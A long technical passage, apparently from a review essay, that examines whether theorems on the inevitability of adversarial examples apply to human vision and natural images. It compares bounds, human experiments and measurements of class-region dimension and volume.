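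A direct calculation gives a higher figure. In the median dark picture, the values sum to about 76 less than the boundary, and no value can rise by more than 1, so at least 76 values must change. A rule that counts the values above 0.5 is even more robust, and fooling it takes a median of about 131 changes. For pictures of this size, fooling the best possible classifier therefore takes between 131 and 325 changes.

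| Measure of change | Enough for half of any interesting class | Enough for 99% | Median dark picture under the brightness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 325 | 633 | 76 |
| Whole pixels changed | 188 | 366 | About 27 |
| ℓ2 distance | 4.7 | 6.3 | 0.55 |

The gap is wider for ℓ2 distance. Dai and Gifford's proof guarantees protection for half of the dark pictures only up to a distance of 0.027. The rule actually protects half of them up to 0.55, which is still far below 4.7.

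### The person in the room

To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room with a monitor and a list of labels. Each picture first goes to a memory, which returns the earlier answer if the picture has appeared before. If the picture is new, the monitor displays it, and the person chooses one label or leaves it unlabelled. The memory ensures that a picture always gets the same answer, even if the person would have answered differently the second time. Dai and Gifford point out that someone could build this room, so it is not merely an abstraction.

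They also assume that at least half of all pictures stay unlabelled. This is reasonable, since nearly all pictures look like static and few labels suit static. If the list did include the label "static", that label would take the place of "unlabelled". All the labelled pictures together then form an interesting class, and so do the pictures with any single label, such as "parachute". So more than half of the labelled pictures become unlabelled after some change to at most 325 values. For a single-label class, the theorem does not determine whether the altered picture gets another label or none.

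Dai and Gifford treat labels as a sign of meaning. They argue that a tiny change can erase the meaning of most meaningful pictures, and that this meaning must also have come from a tiny change.

### Are line drawings the small changes?

They suggest that line drawings are changes of this kind. In their illustration, the outline of a parachute is easy to see over both a photograph and random static. A line across a picture covers a number of pixels roughly proportional to the picture's width, and the bound also grows in proportion to the width. The 188 pixels in the example would be enough to draw a circle about 60 pixels across with a line one pixel thick.

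This reading fails for ℓ2 distance, as Dai and Gifford acknowledge. Drawing that circle in white on black moves the picture by 23.7, about five times the limit of 4.7. To stay within the limit, the line could have only a fifth of full contrast. With many more bits per value it could have only 7%, and the permitted contrast shrinks further as the picture and the circle grow. Dai and Gifford cite research on people who see faces in toast as evidence that vision is sensitive to certain small cues, but they don't describe what the small changes in ℓ2 distance look like.

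The theorem guarantees that most labelled pictures can lose their label, but drawing a parachute on static gives a label to a picture that had none. If more than half of all pictures are unlabelled, they do not form an interesting class, so the theorem does not guarantee that a typical piece of static is close to anything meaningful. That a parachute can be drawn on almost any background is therefore a fact about human vision, not a consequence of the theorem.

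The visibility of line drawings is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain why people respond to lines in particular. It holds for any way of labelling pictures, including that of an observer who is blind to lines and judges only average colour.

### What "most images" counts

A more serious difficulty is that "most" in this theorem means most of the labelled pictures, with each possible picture counted once. Photographs and drawings, which are what people think of as labelled pictures, may be a negligible share of the total.

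Nobody seems to have published this objection to Dai and Gifford in particular. Pal and colleagues come closest, with the general complaint that impossibility results "can be too general to be applicable to natural data distributions". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review the inevitability theorems and their assumptions without discussing this one. The objection therefore has to be argued from the theorem's definitions.

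For example, suppose an observer looks only at a round patch 46 pixels across, which contains about 5,000 values. The observer labels the picture "disc" if the average of those values is above 0.6 and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. In static, the average is almost always very close to 0.5, so the labelled pictures are a tiny share of all possible pictures and form an interesting class.

Each rise of 0.001 in the average makes such pictures several hundred times rarer, so more than 99% of the labelled pictures barely qualify, with an average between 0.6 and 0.601. Setting six of the brightest values in the patch to zero is enough to remove the label, which is well within the theorem's bound of 325 values.

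A clear disc with an average of 0.9 in the patch loses its label only if at least 1,500 values change and the picture moves by at least 21 in ℓ2 distance. Both figures are more than four times the limits for half of the class. Clear discs are safe from small changes, but they are so rare among all pictures labelled "disc" that they don't affect the theorem.

The same reasoning applies to people if they can recognise objects in static. Requiring a pixel to have one exact colour reduces the number of qualifying pictures by a factor of about 17 million. A photograph constrains almost every pixel, since it needs smooth sky, continuous edges and consistent shading, while a shape in static constrains only the pixels within the shape, and constrains them less if the shape is faint. If each possible picture counts once, the typical labelled picture is therefore a barely recognisable pattern surrounded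 by static.

By a rough calculation, photographs could be a tiny share of the pictures people would label. If a lossless file format halves the size of every photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, there can be at most about 2^602,112 such photographs. Almost anyone would also label a solid white disc in static. If the disc always fills the same 5,000 values, there are 2^1,164,224 such pictures, so photographs are at most about one in 2^562,112 of the pictures people would label.

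The theorem allows a share of pictures up to 2·exp(−2c²) to be safe. This doesn't fall below the share of pictures that are photographs until c reaches about 441, which corresponds to changing about 171,000 values, more than the 150,528 in a picture of this size. So under these assumptions, the theorem by itself doesn't guarantee that even one photograph is vulnerable to a change of any size.

Experiments show how different a network's class region can be from the photographs people associate with its label. Salvatore and colleagues started with static and altered it step by step until a network confidently assigned it to a chosen class. The resulting pictures looked like noise. For ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, they varied substantially in an estimated 130,000 or more of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. CLIP, a model that matches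 pictures with text, produced similar results, even when the text was a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues treat the photographs as the human counterpart of the network's region. That comparison favours people, because a person's class region also includes drawings, patterns in static and every photograph with a little added grain. The same search on a person might stop at a faint dog in static. Like the network's result, that image would look mostly like noise, but the person could see the dog in it. For a few classes in the most robust networks tested, the search did produce recognisable horses, dogs and deer, so a noisy starting point doesn't by itself make the results unrecognisable.

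### When the memory stores a mistake

The memory in the room raises a separate problem because it makes accidental errors permanent. Suppose the person presses the wrong key once in a million viewings. Each picture has 38 million neighbours that differ from it in one value, so if the person labelled all of them, about 38 would have a wrong label. Almost every picture, including the clearest photograph, would then have a differently labelled neighbour one value away.

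Greater care would not help much, because about 700 trillion pictures differ from a given one in exactly two values. Even if the person slipped only once in a billion viewings, hundreds of thousands of those pictures would get accidental labels. If the person saw one of them again with the room's memory switched off, they would almost certainly give it the usual label, so the boundary between it and the given picture reflects a slip rather than a difference in how the two look.

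This objection also appears to be unpublished, but *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a related result about machines. If a classifier reproduces every label in its training data, including labels flipped at random, then with enough training examples at least a quarter of ordinary inputs are either mislabelled or close to a mislabelled point. The result holds for any such classifier and any distribution confined to a bounded region.

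The number of examples needed is very large, however, because they must cover the input space densely. For pictures of handwritten digits with 784 values each, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would require more than 10^784 examples. They also show that such a requirement can be unavoidable. On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can memorise an exponentially large set of examples that contains random mistakes and still be robust almost everywhere, because the mistakes are too far apart to affect most points.

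A real room would have the same problem. Someone could build it, but they couldn't fill its memory with the complete table of labels that the theorem requires. At one picture a second, a person could label about 2.5 billion pictures in 80 years, and few of them would be neighbours unless someone chose them deliberately. Almost every entry in the table would be a label that the person would have given to a picture nobody will ever show them.

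Assuming that slips are random may also be too pessimistic. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, mistakes by human labellers harmed robustness less than random mistakes at the same rate. This may be because people mostly err on ambiguous pictures, which already lie near a boundary. But an observer can press the wrong key on any picture.

The construction is easily repaired by defining each picture's label as the answer the person would give most often over many independent viewings, with a fixed rule for ties, rather than the first answer given. Occasional slips then have no effect, and the theorem still applies because each picture has one label. This repair assumes that the person has a stable most common answer despite internal noise. It also doesn't change the number of possible pictures, so most labelled pictures may still be patterns in static.

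### What the theorem establishes about people

Dai and Gifford's theorem does apply to the room, which is a real classifier. The theorem holds however the table of labels is completed, so the missing answers don't affect the proof. It rules out the claim that human labels are stable across nearly all the pictures people would label. A machine that reproduced those labels perfectly would be just as sensitive.

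Dai and Gifford conclude from this that a vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to every small change, because people aren't. They propose studying the small changes that people respond to and perhaps training machines on them. That proposal doesn't depend on photographs being vulnerable.

A defender could also try to make the theorem apply to photographs by narrowing the labels. Suppose the person labels a picture only if it is a clean photograph of a dog. This excludes the patterns in static, and the theorem guarantees that small changes can remove most of the remaining pictures from the class. But the typical member would now be a photograph with almost as much grain as the person will accept as clean. With a few more specks, the person might no longer label it, even though the dog would still be perfectly visible.

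Dai and Gifford's theorem concerns hard decisions, in which each picture gets one label. They leave open whether it applies to the graded judgements that may lie behind those decisions. For the observer of discs, lowering the average brightness from 0.6004 to 0.5999 removes the label, but if the observer's confidence rose smoothly with brightness, that confidence would hardly change.

A theorem about the pictures that people see would have to weight each picture by how often it occurs. It would then need an assumption about how tightly those pictures cluster, which Dai and Gifford avoided making.

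## Would the guaranteed change erase an object or turn it into another?

When a network labels an altered peacock "scorpion", the picture has left the peacock region and entered the scorpion region. Most of the theorems guarantee only that a picture can be moved out of its original region. The proof by Shafahi and colleagues, for example, treats all the other labels as one combined region and measures how close a picture lies to it. If one of those labels is "nothing recognisable", it may cover nearly all of the nearby pictures in that combined region. The guaranteed change might then make a cat unrecognisable without making it look like a dog.

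The distinction between erasing an object and turning it into another disappears for a classifier with only two labels. It also matters less in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which requires the altered picture to be one the generator can produce. If every such picture shows a recognisable object, a change that takes a picture out of one class must put it in another.

In other cases, turning an object into another can take a much larger change than erasing it. Suppose an observer calls a picture "bright" if its values average at least 0.6, "dark" if they average at most 0.4, and "neither" otherwise. If every picture with 150,528 values counts equally, an ℓ2 change of only about 0.002 is enough to turn the typical bright picture into "neither", because nearly all bright pictures barely qualify as bright. Turning a bright picture into a dark one takes a change of at least 78, about half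 the distance between two random pictures.

### What a "don't know" answer protects

Shafahi and colleagues briefly consider a classifier that can answer "I don't know". The regions with object labels might then fill very little of the cube, and adversarial examples might be avoidable. But they add that an adversary could still easily push pictures into the "don't know" class. This is a successful attack by their definition, so adding the class helps only if "don't know" is not counted as an error.

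Shrinking the object regions makes erasing easier. If a class is spread evenly over a region that fills half of the cube, the isoperimetric inequality for the cube implies that at least 79% of the class lies within 0.5 of another label. If the region fills only a millionth of the cube, at least 99.9% of the class does.

The protection against switching is limited too. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that an option to reject pictures at most doubles the distance at which a classifier can be robust. In his definition, a classifier may reject an altered picture but makes an error if it rejects an unaltered one.

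The proof turns an observer who may reject pictures into one who must always choose a label. Suppose the first observer labels a picture correctly and never mislabels a version within distance ε of it, though they may reject some of those versions. The second observer sees a version altered by at most ε/2. If the first would accept that version, the second copies the first's label. Otherwise, the second looks for a picture within ε/2 of the altered one that the first would accept, and copies the label for that picture. The search succeeds because the original qualifies. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the copied label is correct.

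Under the brightness rule, an observer who has no "neither" option and divides pictures at an average brightness of 0.5 is safe from switching up to a distance of 39 on the bright and dark pictures. Adding the option exactly doubles that distance, to 78.

Tramèr's result also turns a guarantee that pictures can be moved out of their class into a guarantee that they can be switched to another. For the two classes that evenly fill opposite halves of the cube, at least 98.6% of a class is vulnerable at a distance of 1. If the observer may also answer "don't know", then in at least one of the classes, at least 98.6% of the pictures either are already mislabeled or rejected when unaltered, or can each be switched to the wrong class by a change of length 2 or less.

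That exception covers almost all pictures of visual static, because people would answer "don't know" to them. People seldom give that answer to clear photographs. So if photographs are spread widely enough for a theorem to rule out robust forced choices, allowing "don't know" cannot protect people against switching from one object to another.

### The cost of a chosen label

An adversary may want a particular label, such as "dog", and not just any label other than "cat". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. Let V be the share of the cube that the target label fills. Expanding the target region by

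√(ln(1/V)/π)

is enough to make it fill at least half of the cube. The usual argument then applies, and expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the volume. The first expansion is the extra cost of choosing the label. It is 0.86 for a region that fills a tenth of the cube, 1.5 for a thousandth and 2.1 for a millionth, whatever the number of dimensions. Since typical distances between pictures grow with √n, the extra cost becomes negligible by comparison.

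The theorem assumes that every class region keeps at least some fixed share of the cube as the dimension grows, so the number of labels cannot grow without limit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the average region has a volume of one divided by the number of labels, and an accurate classifier should give every class a substantial region. But their measurements suggest that photographs of each class occupy an exponentially small part of the cube, so a classifier could label them all correctly with tiny regions.

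They also tested the prediction on networks, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures grouped by which program made them. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. The table shows their averages converted into ℓ2 distances.

| Pictures | 64 by 64, any other label | 64 by 64, chosen label | 400 by 400, any other label | 400 by 400, chosen label |
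|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Food | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| AI-generated | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Changing an image to a chosen label took at most about twice the distance needed to change it to any other label. This ratio fell as resolution increased for seeds and food but rose slightly for the AI-generated pictures. Each network had to choose one of its 10 to 30 labels, so it could never answer "nothing recognisable".

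People meet the condition on the number of labels, because their vocabulary doesn't grow when a picture gains pixels, but they probably fail the condition on volume. For the earlier observer, who sees a disc when the 5,000 values in a fixed patch average more than 0.6, the pictures that show a disc fill only about 10⁻¹³⁴ of the cube. The formula allows an extra distance of up to 10, and the actual distance from typical static to a disc is about 7, or 4.5% of the distance between two random pictures.

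In a picture ten times as wide, the patch contains 500,000 values, and both distances are ten times as large. The required change therefore stays at 4.5% instead of becoming negligible. The same should happen with any object that people recognise by its overall pattern of light and dark, because its region of the cube shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Images with nothing recognisable in them still fill a large share of the cube, so for people, the argument supports the claim that a small change can erase an object, but not that it can turn the object into another.

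### Evidence of switching in people

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested in people both whether a change could erase an object and whether it could turn it into another. The experiment altered pictures by up to 30 in ℓ2 distance, using alterations designed with networks trained to resist small changes. Each picture had 150,528 values, and two photographs in the collection were typically about 130 apart by the same measure. People saw each picture briefly and chose one of nine animal categories.

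When the networks were used only to push pictures out of their original category, people chose a different category about 90% of the time. This doesn't establish that they saw a different object, because they couldn't answer "none of these". If the pictures had become unrecognisable and people had guessed at random, eight out of nine answers, or 89%, would still have been wrong.

The attempts to reach a chosen category are more informative. People picked the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so the alterations did more than spoil the pictures. But a faint resemblance to a dog may be enough to make someone choose "dog" from a list of nine, even if they would not have mentioned a dog unprompted. The success rate rose to 70% when the pictures started as static, although Gaziv and colleagues note that for some categories the results were often unconvincing.

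### The size of a network's class regions

A small change to almost any picture can make an ordinary network give it any of the network's labels. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this to the size of the class regions. They define a class region as all the inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled each region by running searches that started from images of static.

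They then estimated the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction available to a CIFAR-10 picture. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for photographs of the same class. Another method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

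To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Two random pictures differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction, and the ellipsoid does nothing to reduce it. In the other d directions, only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts.

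With 10 dimensions, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as the 512 between two random CIFAR-10 pictures. In a simulation with all 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50. The formula gives only 11 for that case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so understates the effect of the short radii.

In the model, a region can have every dimension and still be far from most pictures, so dimension alone does not determine vulnerability. When d equals D, the first term vanishes and the distance depends only on how far the region extends. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people still recognise objects when random noise moves a picture by up to about 30. A person's region for "cat" therefore extends in practically every direction around a clear photograph of a cat. If R is 30 in a space with 150,528 dimensions, the formula places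 the region about 128 from a random picture, compared with 158 for a region with very few dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, which lay farther from random static. As the dimension fell, the average squared distance rose from nearly zero to about 600. For the "truck" class, starting from photographs instead of static gave slightly shorter distances but a similar pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250.

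This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the threshold. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on photographs they label correctly, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. A 90% threshold therefore includes most of an ordinary network's usual answers but excludes many of a robust network's. The robust networks' regions might look larger if the threshold were matched to each network's usual confidence.

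*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the opposite trend for random noise and common types of image damage. Networks coped better with these when their class regions had more dimensions. Class regions also tended to have more dimensions in wider networks and in those trained on more data. Both results can be true, because random damage and deliberately chosen changes test different things, but a low dimension is not a general sign of good vision.

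### Is the comparison with people fair?

The human figure of 10 covers only photographs, so comparing it with 3,060 favours people. The cat photographs that a network labels correctly are largely the same ones, so their participation ratio would also be about 10.

Adding faint static to the photographs would not close the gap. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in 10 directions, with an average standard deviation of 0.25 per value. Static with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make them vary in all 3,072 directions, but the participation ratio would rise only from 10 to about 13, because the photographs would vary only slightly in each new direction.

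Figures drawn on static could close much more of the gap. A cat's silhouette might fix 300 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and leave the rest random. The remaining 724 pixels have 2,172 color values that vary independently, so these pictures have a participation ratio of 2,172. If people call them cats, the human region contains a set with far more dimensions than the samples from the most robust networks.

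Networks also lack the option people have of answering that an image shows no object. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that training teaches networks to tell objects apart, but not necessarily to distinguish objects from things that are not objects. This could explain why networks confidently label static as an object, but it cannot explain every disagreement with people.

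Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People mostly agreed with one another, so the pictures were not meaningless to them. On pictures made to set it against another network, each network matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority answer of other people matched 85% to 87% of the time. The design favours disagreement, but 17 networks not used to make the pictures also agreed with people less often (67%) than people agreed with one another (81%).

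### How to measure the human region

A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to people and networks, and the method of Fort and colleagues could be a starting point. They took random flat slices through the space of pictures and searched each slice for a picture that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. Two flat surfaces in a space with D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, as a line and a plane do in ordinary space. So if the search starts to succeed in slices with d dimensions, the class region has about D − d dimensions. By this estimate, the class regions of CIFAR-10 networks have more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions.

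Nobody appears to have tried this with people, but we can estimate what might happen. Suppose a random slice passes through a plain grey picture and has half of the available dimensions. For any photograph of a cat, the slice contains a version with about half the contrast, covered in static-like noise as strong as the faded image. Many people would probably still see the cat. If so, this method would give the human region at least 75,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, even though photographs of cats have a participation ratio of only about 20.

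Distances would be more informative about robustness than dimensions. Experimenters could gradually alter a photograph of a cat and ask people to describe what they see in their own words, accepting "nothing recognisable" as an answer. They could then find the smallest change after which most people no longer report a cat, and the smallest after which most report a dog. Starting from static instead would show how close a typical meaningless picture is to a recognisable one.

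Researchers would need a different search to find the outer limits of the region. They would look for the largest changes after which people still report a cat. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers have methods for measuring human responses to controlled changes, but have not applied them to large changes that keep the same label.

The experimenters cannot get gradients from people, so they would have to use networks to propose changes, as Gaziv and colleagues did. The size of a successful change would give an upper limit on the distance to another label, but a failed search would not give a lower limit.

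## Are natural images spread out in the way the theorems assume?

The theorems in the earlier table start from an assumption about how the data are spread and derive vulnerability from it. Pal and colleagues worked in the other direction. They supposed that a robust classifier exists and asked what the data must then be like. They proved that at least one class must be localized, which means that nearly all its probability lies in an exponentially small part of the input space. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

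Their inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier is correct on at least 1 − δ of inputs under every change of up to ε. The proof then has four steps:

1. The classifier must do at least this well on some class, because no average can exceed all of its parts.
2. Call the part of that class's region where no other label lies within ε the core. At least 1 − δ of the class's probability lies in the core.
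3. Thicken the core by ε in every direction. The result still fits inside the class region.
4. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives the least volume that a thickened set can have. For the result to fit, the core can have at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, which is less than exp(−nε).

As the number of dimensions grows, more of a ball's volume lies near its surface. A peel one hundredth of the radius thick makes up about 3% of an ordinary orange's volume. In 3,072 dimensions, the same peel would make up all but about four parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume.

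"Exponentially small" is less impressive than it sounds, because by the same arithmetic, shrinking a class by 1% in every direction is enough to achieve it. The theorem also assumes that no input lies within ε of the ball's edge, so all the data fit into a ball of radius 1 − ε. That smaller ball has at most exp(−nε) of the total volume, even if no robust classifier exists. The exponential factor therefore already follows from the assumption, and the robust classifier adds that the small volume is a share of one class region instead of the whole ball.

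### Separation as well as small volume

Localization alone does not make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could occupy the same small region and be impossible to tell apart even without an adversary. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for classes that are also well separated. Each class must have a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. The classifier assigns each class its own set plus a border of width ε, leaving out any overlaps. An adversary who can move pictures by ε then succeeds on at most δ + γ of them. The proof relies on the separation and does not require the sets to have small volume.

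Their example on a sphere shows how the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues can fail to constrain such data. One class lies in a cap within an angle of 0.1 of a pole. Every angle from 0 to 0.1 is equally common, so the points are concentrated near the pole. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class has infinite density at the pole, which makes the theorem's bound vacuous. A boundary along the edge of the cap separates the classes perfectly, and a step of 0.01 can carry only 10% of the first class and almost none of the second across it, in any number of dimensions.

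This classifier is only modestly robust, because a step of 0.1 can cause any point in the first class to be misclassified. If each class instead had its own hemisphere and were concentrated near its own pole in the same way, a step of 0.1 could cause about 6% of each class to be misclassified. If the classes were spread evenly over those hemispheres, the figure would be about 97% in 500 dimensions.

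### Arguing from human robustness

Pal and colleagues apply their first theorem to photographs. They argue that photographs must be localized because people and some machine defences classify them robustly, and write that "we now know that natural image distributions are concentrated". The inference is fair for the machine defences, because some of them come with a proof that no change below a given size alters the answer. For people, the argument assumes that human vision is robust to the worst possible change, so it is circular when the question is whether human vision escapes the theorems.

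Even if we grant that people are robust, this tells us little about how localized photographs are. Applying the cube theorem in reverse gives a version of the result without the condition about the edge. Suppose people named 99% of some class correctly under every change of up to 30 to a picture with 150,528 values. That 99% would have to occupy no more than the volume of a cube with sides of about 0.98. A class could meet this requirement while filling almost the full range of every value. To show that photographs are far more localized than that, we would need a measurement that doesn't depend on any observer.

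### Measuring the volume of a class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made such a measurement in 2026 on the pictures of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes that they also used for their attacks. For each class, they turned the axes to match the directions in which its pictures vary most, measured the range of the pictures along every axis, and multiplied the ranges together. This gives the volume of a box that contains every sampled picture. They then converted the volume into a localization rate,

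λ = −ln(volume)/n.

The box has the same volume as a cube with sides of e^(−λ). For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the side of the equivalent cube fell from 0.45 to 0.05. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a larger picture are nearly the same, so the box is thin in the extra directions.

| Pictures | Average λ of a class, 32 by 32 | Average λ of a class, 96 by 96 | λ of the whole collection, 96 by 96 | λ/π for a class, 32 by 32 | λ/π for a class, 96 by 96 |
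|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| AI-generated | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Most of the localization is common to the whole collection. At 96 by 96, all the seed pictures together have a λ of 2.31, and restricting the collection to a single kind of seed adds only 0.60. The smoothness that all photographs share makes the cube theorem inapplicable to them, but it doesn't separate one class from another.

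The λ/π columns show the approximate mean squared change per value at which the cube theorem starts to give a guarantee. A class that fits into a volume of e^(−λn) must have a density bound of at least e^(λn). If γ now stands for the mean squared change per value, so that ε² = nγ, the theorem's exponential term is e^(−πnγ). The product of the two is very large when γ is below about λ/π, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that range.

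The mean squared difference between two random pictures is 1/6 per value, or about 0.17. λ/π is higher than that for every class that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list, at every resolution. An adversary allowed a mean squared change of 1/4 could replace any picture with plain grey, and the largest possible change, from a black picture to a white one, is 1. Attacks that fool networks typically make changes of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. For the theorem to apply to changes of 10⁻⁴, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, so the class would have to fill 99.97% of the range in an average direction.

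Classifiers can avoid the theorems' conclusion this way only if they give a class a much larger region than its members occupy. Suppose a classifier used the label "pumpkin" only inside a region with a λ of 2.91, and images of pumpkin seeds filled that region evenly. For a region this small, the isoperimetric inequality for the cube implies that at least 99% of the class lies within 0.005 of an image with another label. To be robust, a classifier must also apply the label to a vast number of pictures that no camera will ever take, such as seeds under heavy grain. People readily label many such pictures.

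### How reliable is the estimate?

The box is a crude tool, and at the highest resolution there were barely enough pictures to use it. A picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and a box has zero volume unless the sample contains more pictures than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with 300 photographs per class and made 100 altered versions of each, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and compression, which gave them about 30,000 pictures per class. They describe this as a numerical device and don't present it as a faithful sample of the class.

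Without the alterations, 300 photographs can vary in at most 299 directions. In the other 27,349 directions, the box's width comes entirely from the alterations, so milder alterations would have given a thinner box and a higher λ.

When pictures barely outnumber dimensions, a sample can show too little variation in some directions by chance. A standard result about random matrices implies that, for 30,000 independent pictures with normally distributed variation, λ would be too high by about 0.03 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96. Altered copies of the same photographs are far from independent, so the real error may be larger, and some of the rise in λ with resolution may be an artefact of the small sample.

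The error would have to be much bigger for the cube theorem to apply to photographs. At 32 by 32, where pictures outnumber dimensions by almost ten to one, λ for seeds is still more than 2,000 times the 0.0003 that a guarantee about changes of 10⁻⁴ requires. As another check, the same procedure would give evenly spread static a λ of about −0.5 at 96 by 96, since a box along tilted axes is larger than the cube. The positive values for photographs therefore reflect a real difference from static, even if the exact figures mean little.

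### Thickening the photographs with noise

Shafahi and colleagues recognized that photographs might lie on a thin sheet with no volume, which would make the density bound infinite. They argued that the theorem still applies, "at least in theory", if one thickens the sheet by adding a little random noise to every pixel value. The noisy pictures then fill a positive volume, so the theorem guarantees adversarial examples for them.

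The reply is correct, but the numbers don't help. Let the noise in each value be spread evenly over an interval of width w. Each photograph then becomes a small cube of volume wⁿ, so the density bound is at most w⁻ⁿ. From this alone, the theorem guarantees something only when the mean squared change exceeds about

ln(1/w)/π.

Noise of up to 8/255 in either direction has a width of 0.063, which gives a threshold of 0.88. Lowering the threshold to 1/6 requires a width of 0.59. The sum of the photograph and the noise must stay between 0 and 1, so the photograph would have to be reduced to 41% of its contrast. For a threshold of 0.001, it would keep 0.3% of its contrast and the result would be static. Variation among the photographs could lower the density further, but the guarantee would then depend on how the photographs are spread, and the noise was meant to avoid that dependence.

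### A vacuous bound proves neither safety nor danger

When the cube theorem gives no guarantee, a robust classifier may or may not exist. One exists for the dark and bright pictures described earlier. The generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues covers cases where none does. If the generator is smooth and has many hidden variables, and no label covers more than half of its pictures, then most of those pictures lie close to a picture with a different label. This holds even when the generator's pictures fill no volume and the cube theorem therefore guarantees nothing.

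An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues gives indirect evidence that spread matters. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST, another standard research collection, until each picture had 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks trained on the photographs were much easier to fool than networks trained on the enlarged digits, even when they had been trained to resist attacks. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the photographs are more complex and so more spread out, which lowers their density bound. But photographs are also harder to classify than digits, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

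### Looking for the safest possible errors

Other researchers have skipped the density bound and estimated concentration directly. They choose an error rate, such as 1%, and search for a set that contains 1% of the pictures and has as few other pictures as possible nearby. If they find one, no theorem can prove that every classifier with that error rate is more vulnerable than one that errs on exactly that set.

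Gilmer and colleagues did this first, with the original MNIST digits, which have 784 values each. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and moved a flat boundary along it until 1% of the digits lay beyond. The average distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. The average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for a network trained to resist attacks. So the geometry of the digits and a 1% error rate together don't explain the ordinary network's fragility.

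How far the digits lie from a half-space depends greatly on its direction. A half-space along a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained 0.01% of them, yet the rest were only 0.084 away on average. For points spread evenly over a sphere, the direction would not matter, because all directions are alike.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the search into a general method. They covered the densest clusters of pictures with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the best result of such a search approaches the true concentration as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together. In practice, their search missed the best arrangement. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, went back to flat boundaries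 and found much safer regions. They also tested both methods on a normal distribution, where the right answer is known.

| Data | Largest change to any value | Starting error rate | After expansion, Mahloujifar and colleagues | After expansion, Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, 784 values (true answer 84.1%) | 1 standard deviation | 50% | No useful estimate | 84.2% |
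| MNIST digits | 0.3 | About 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 5% to 6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16/255 | About 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

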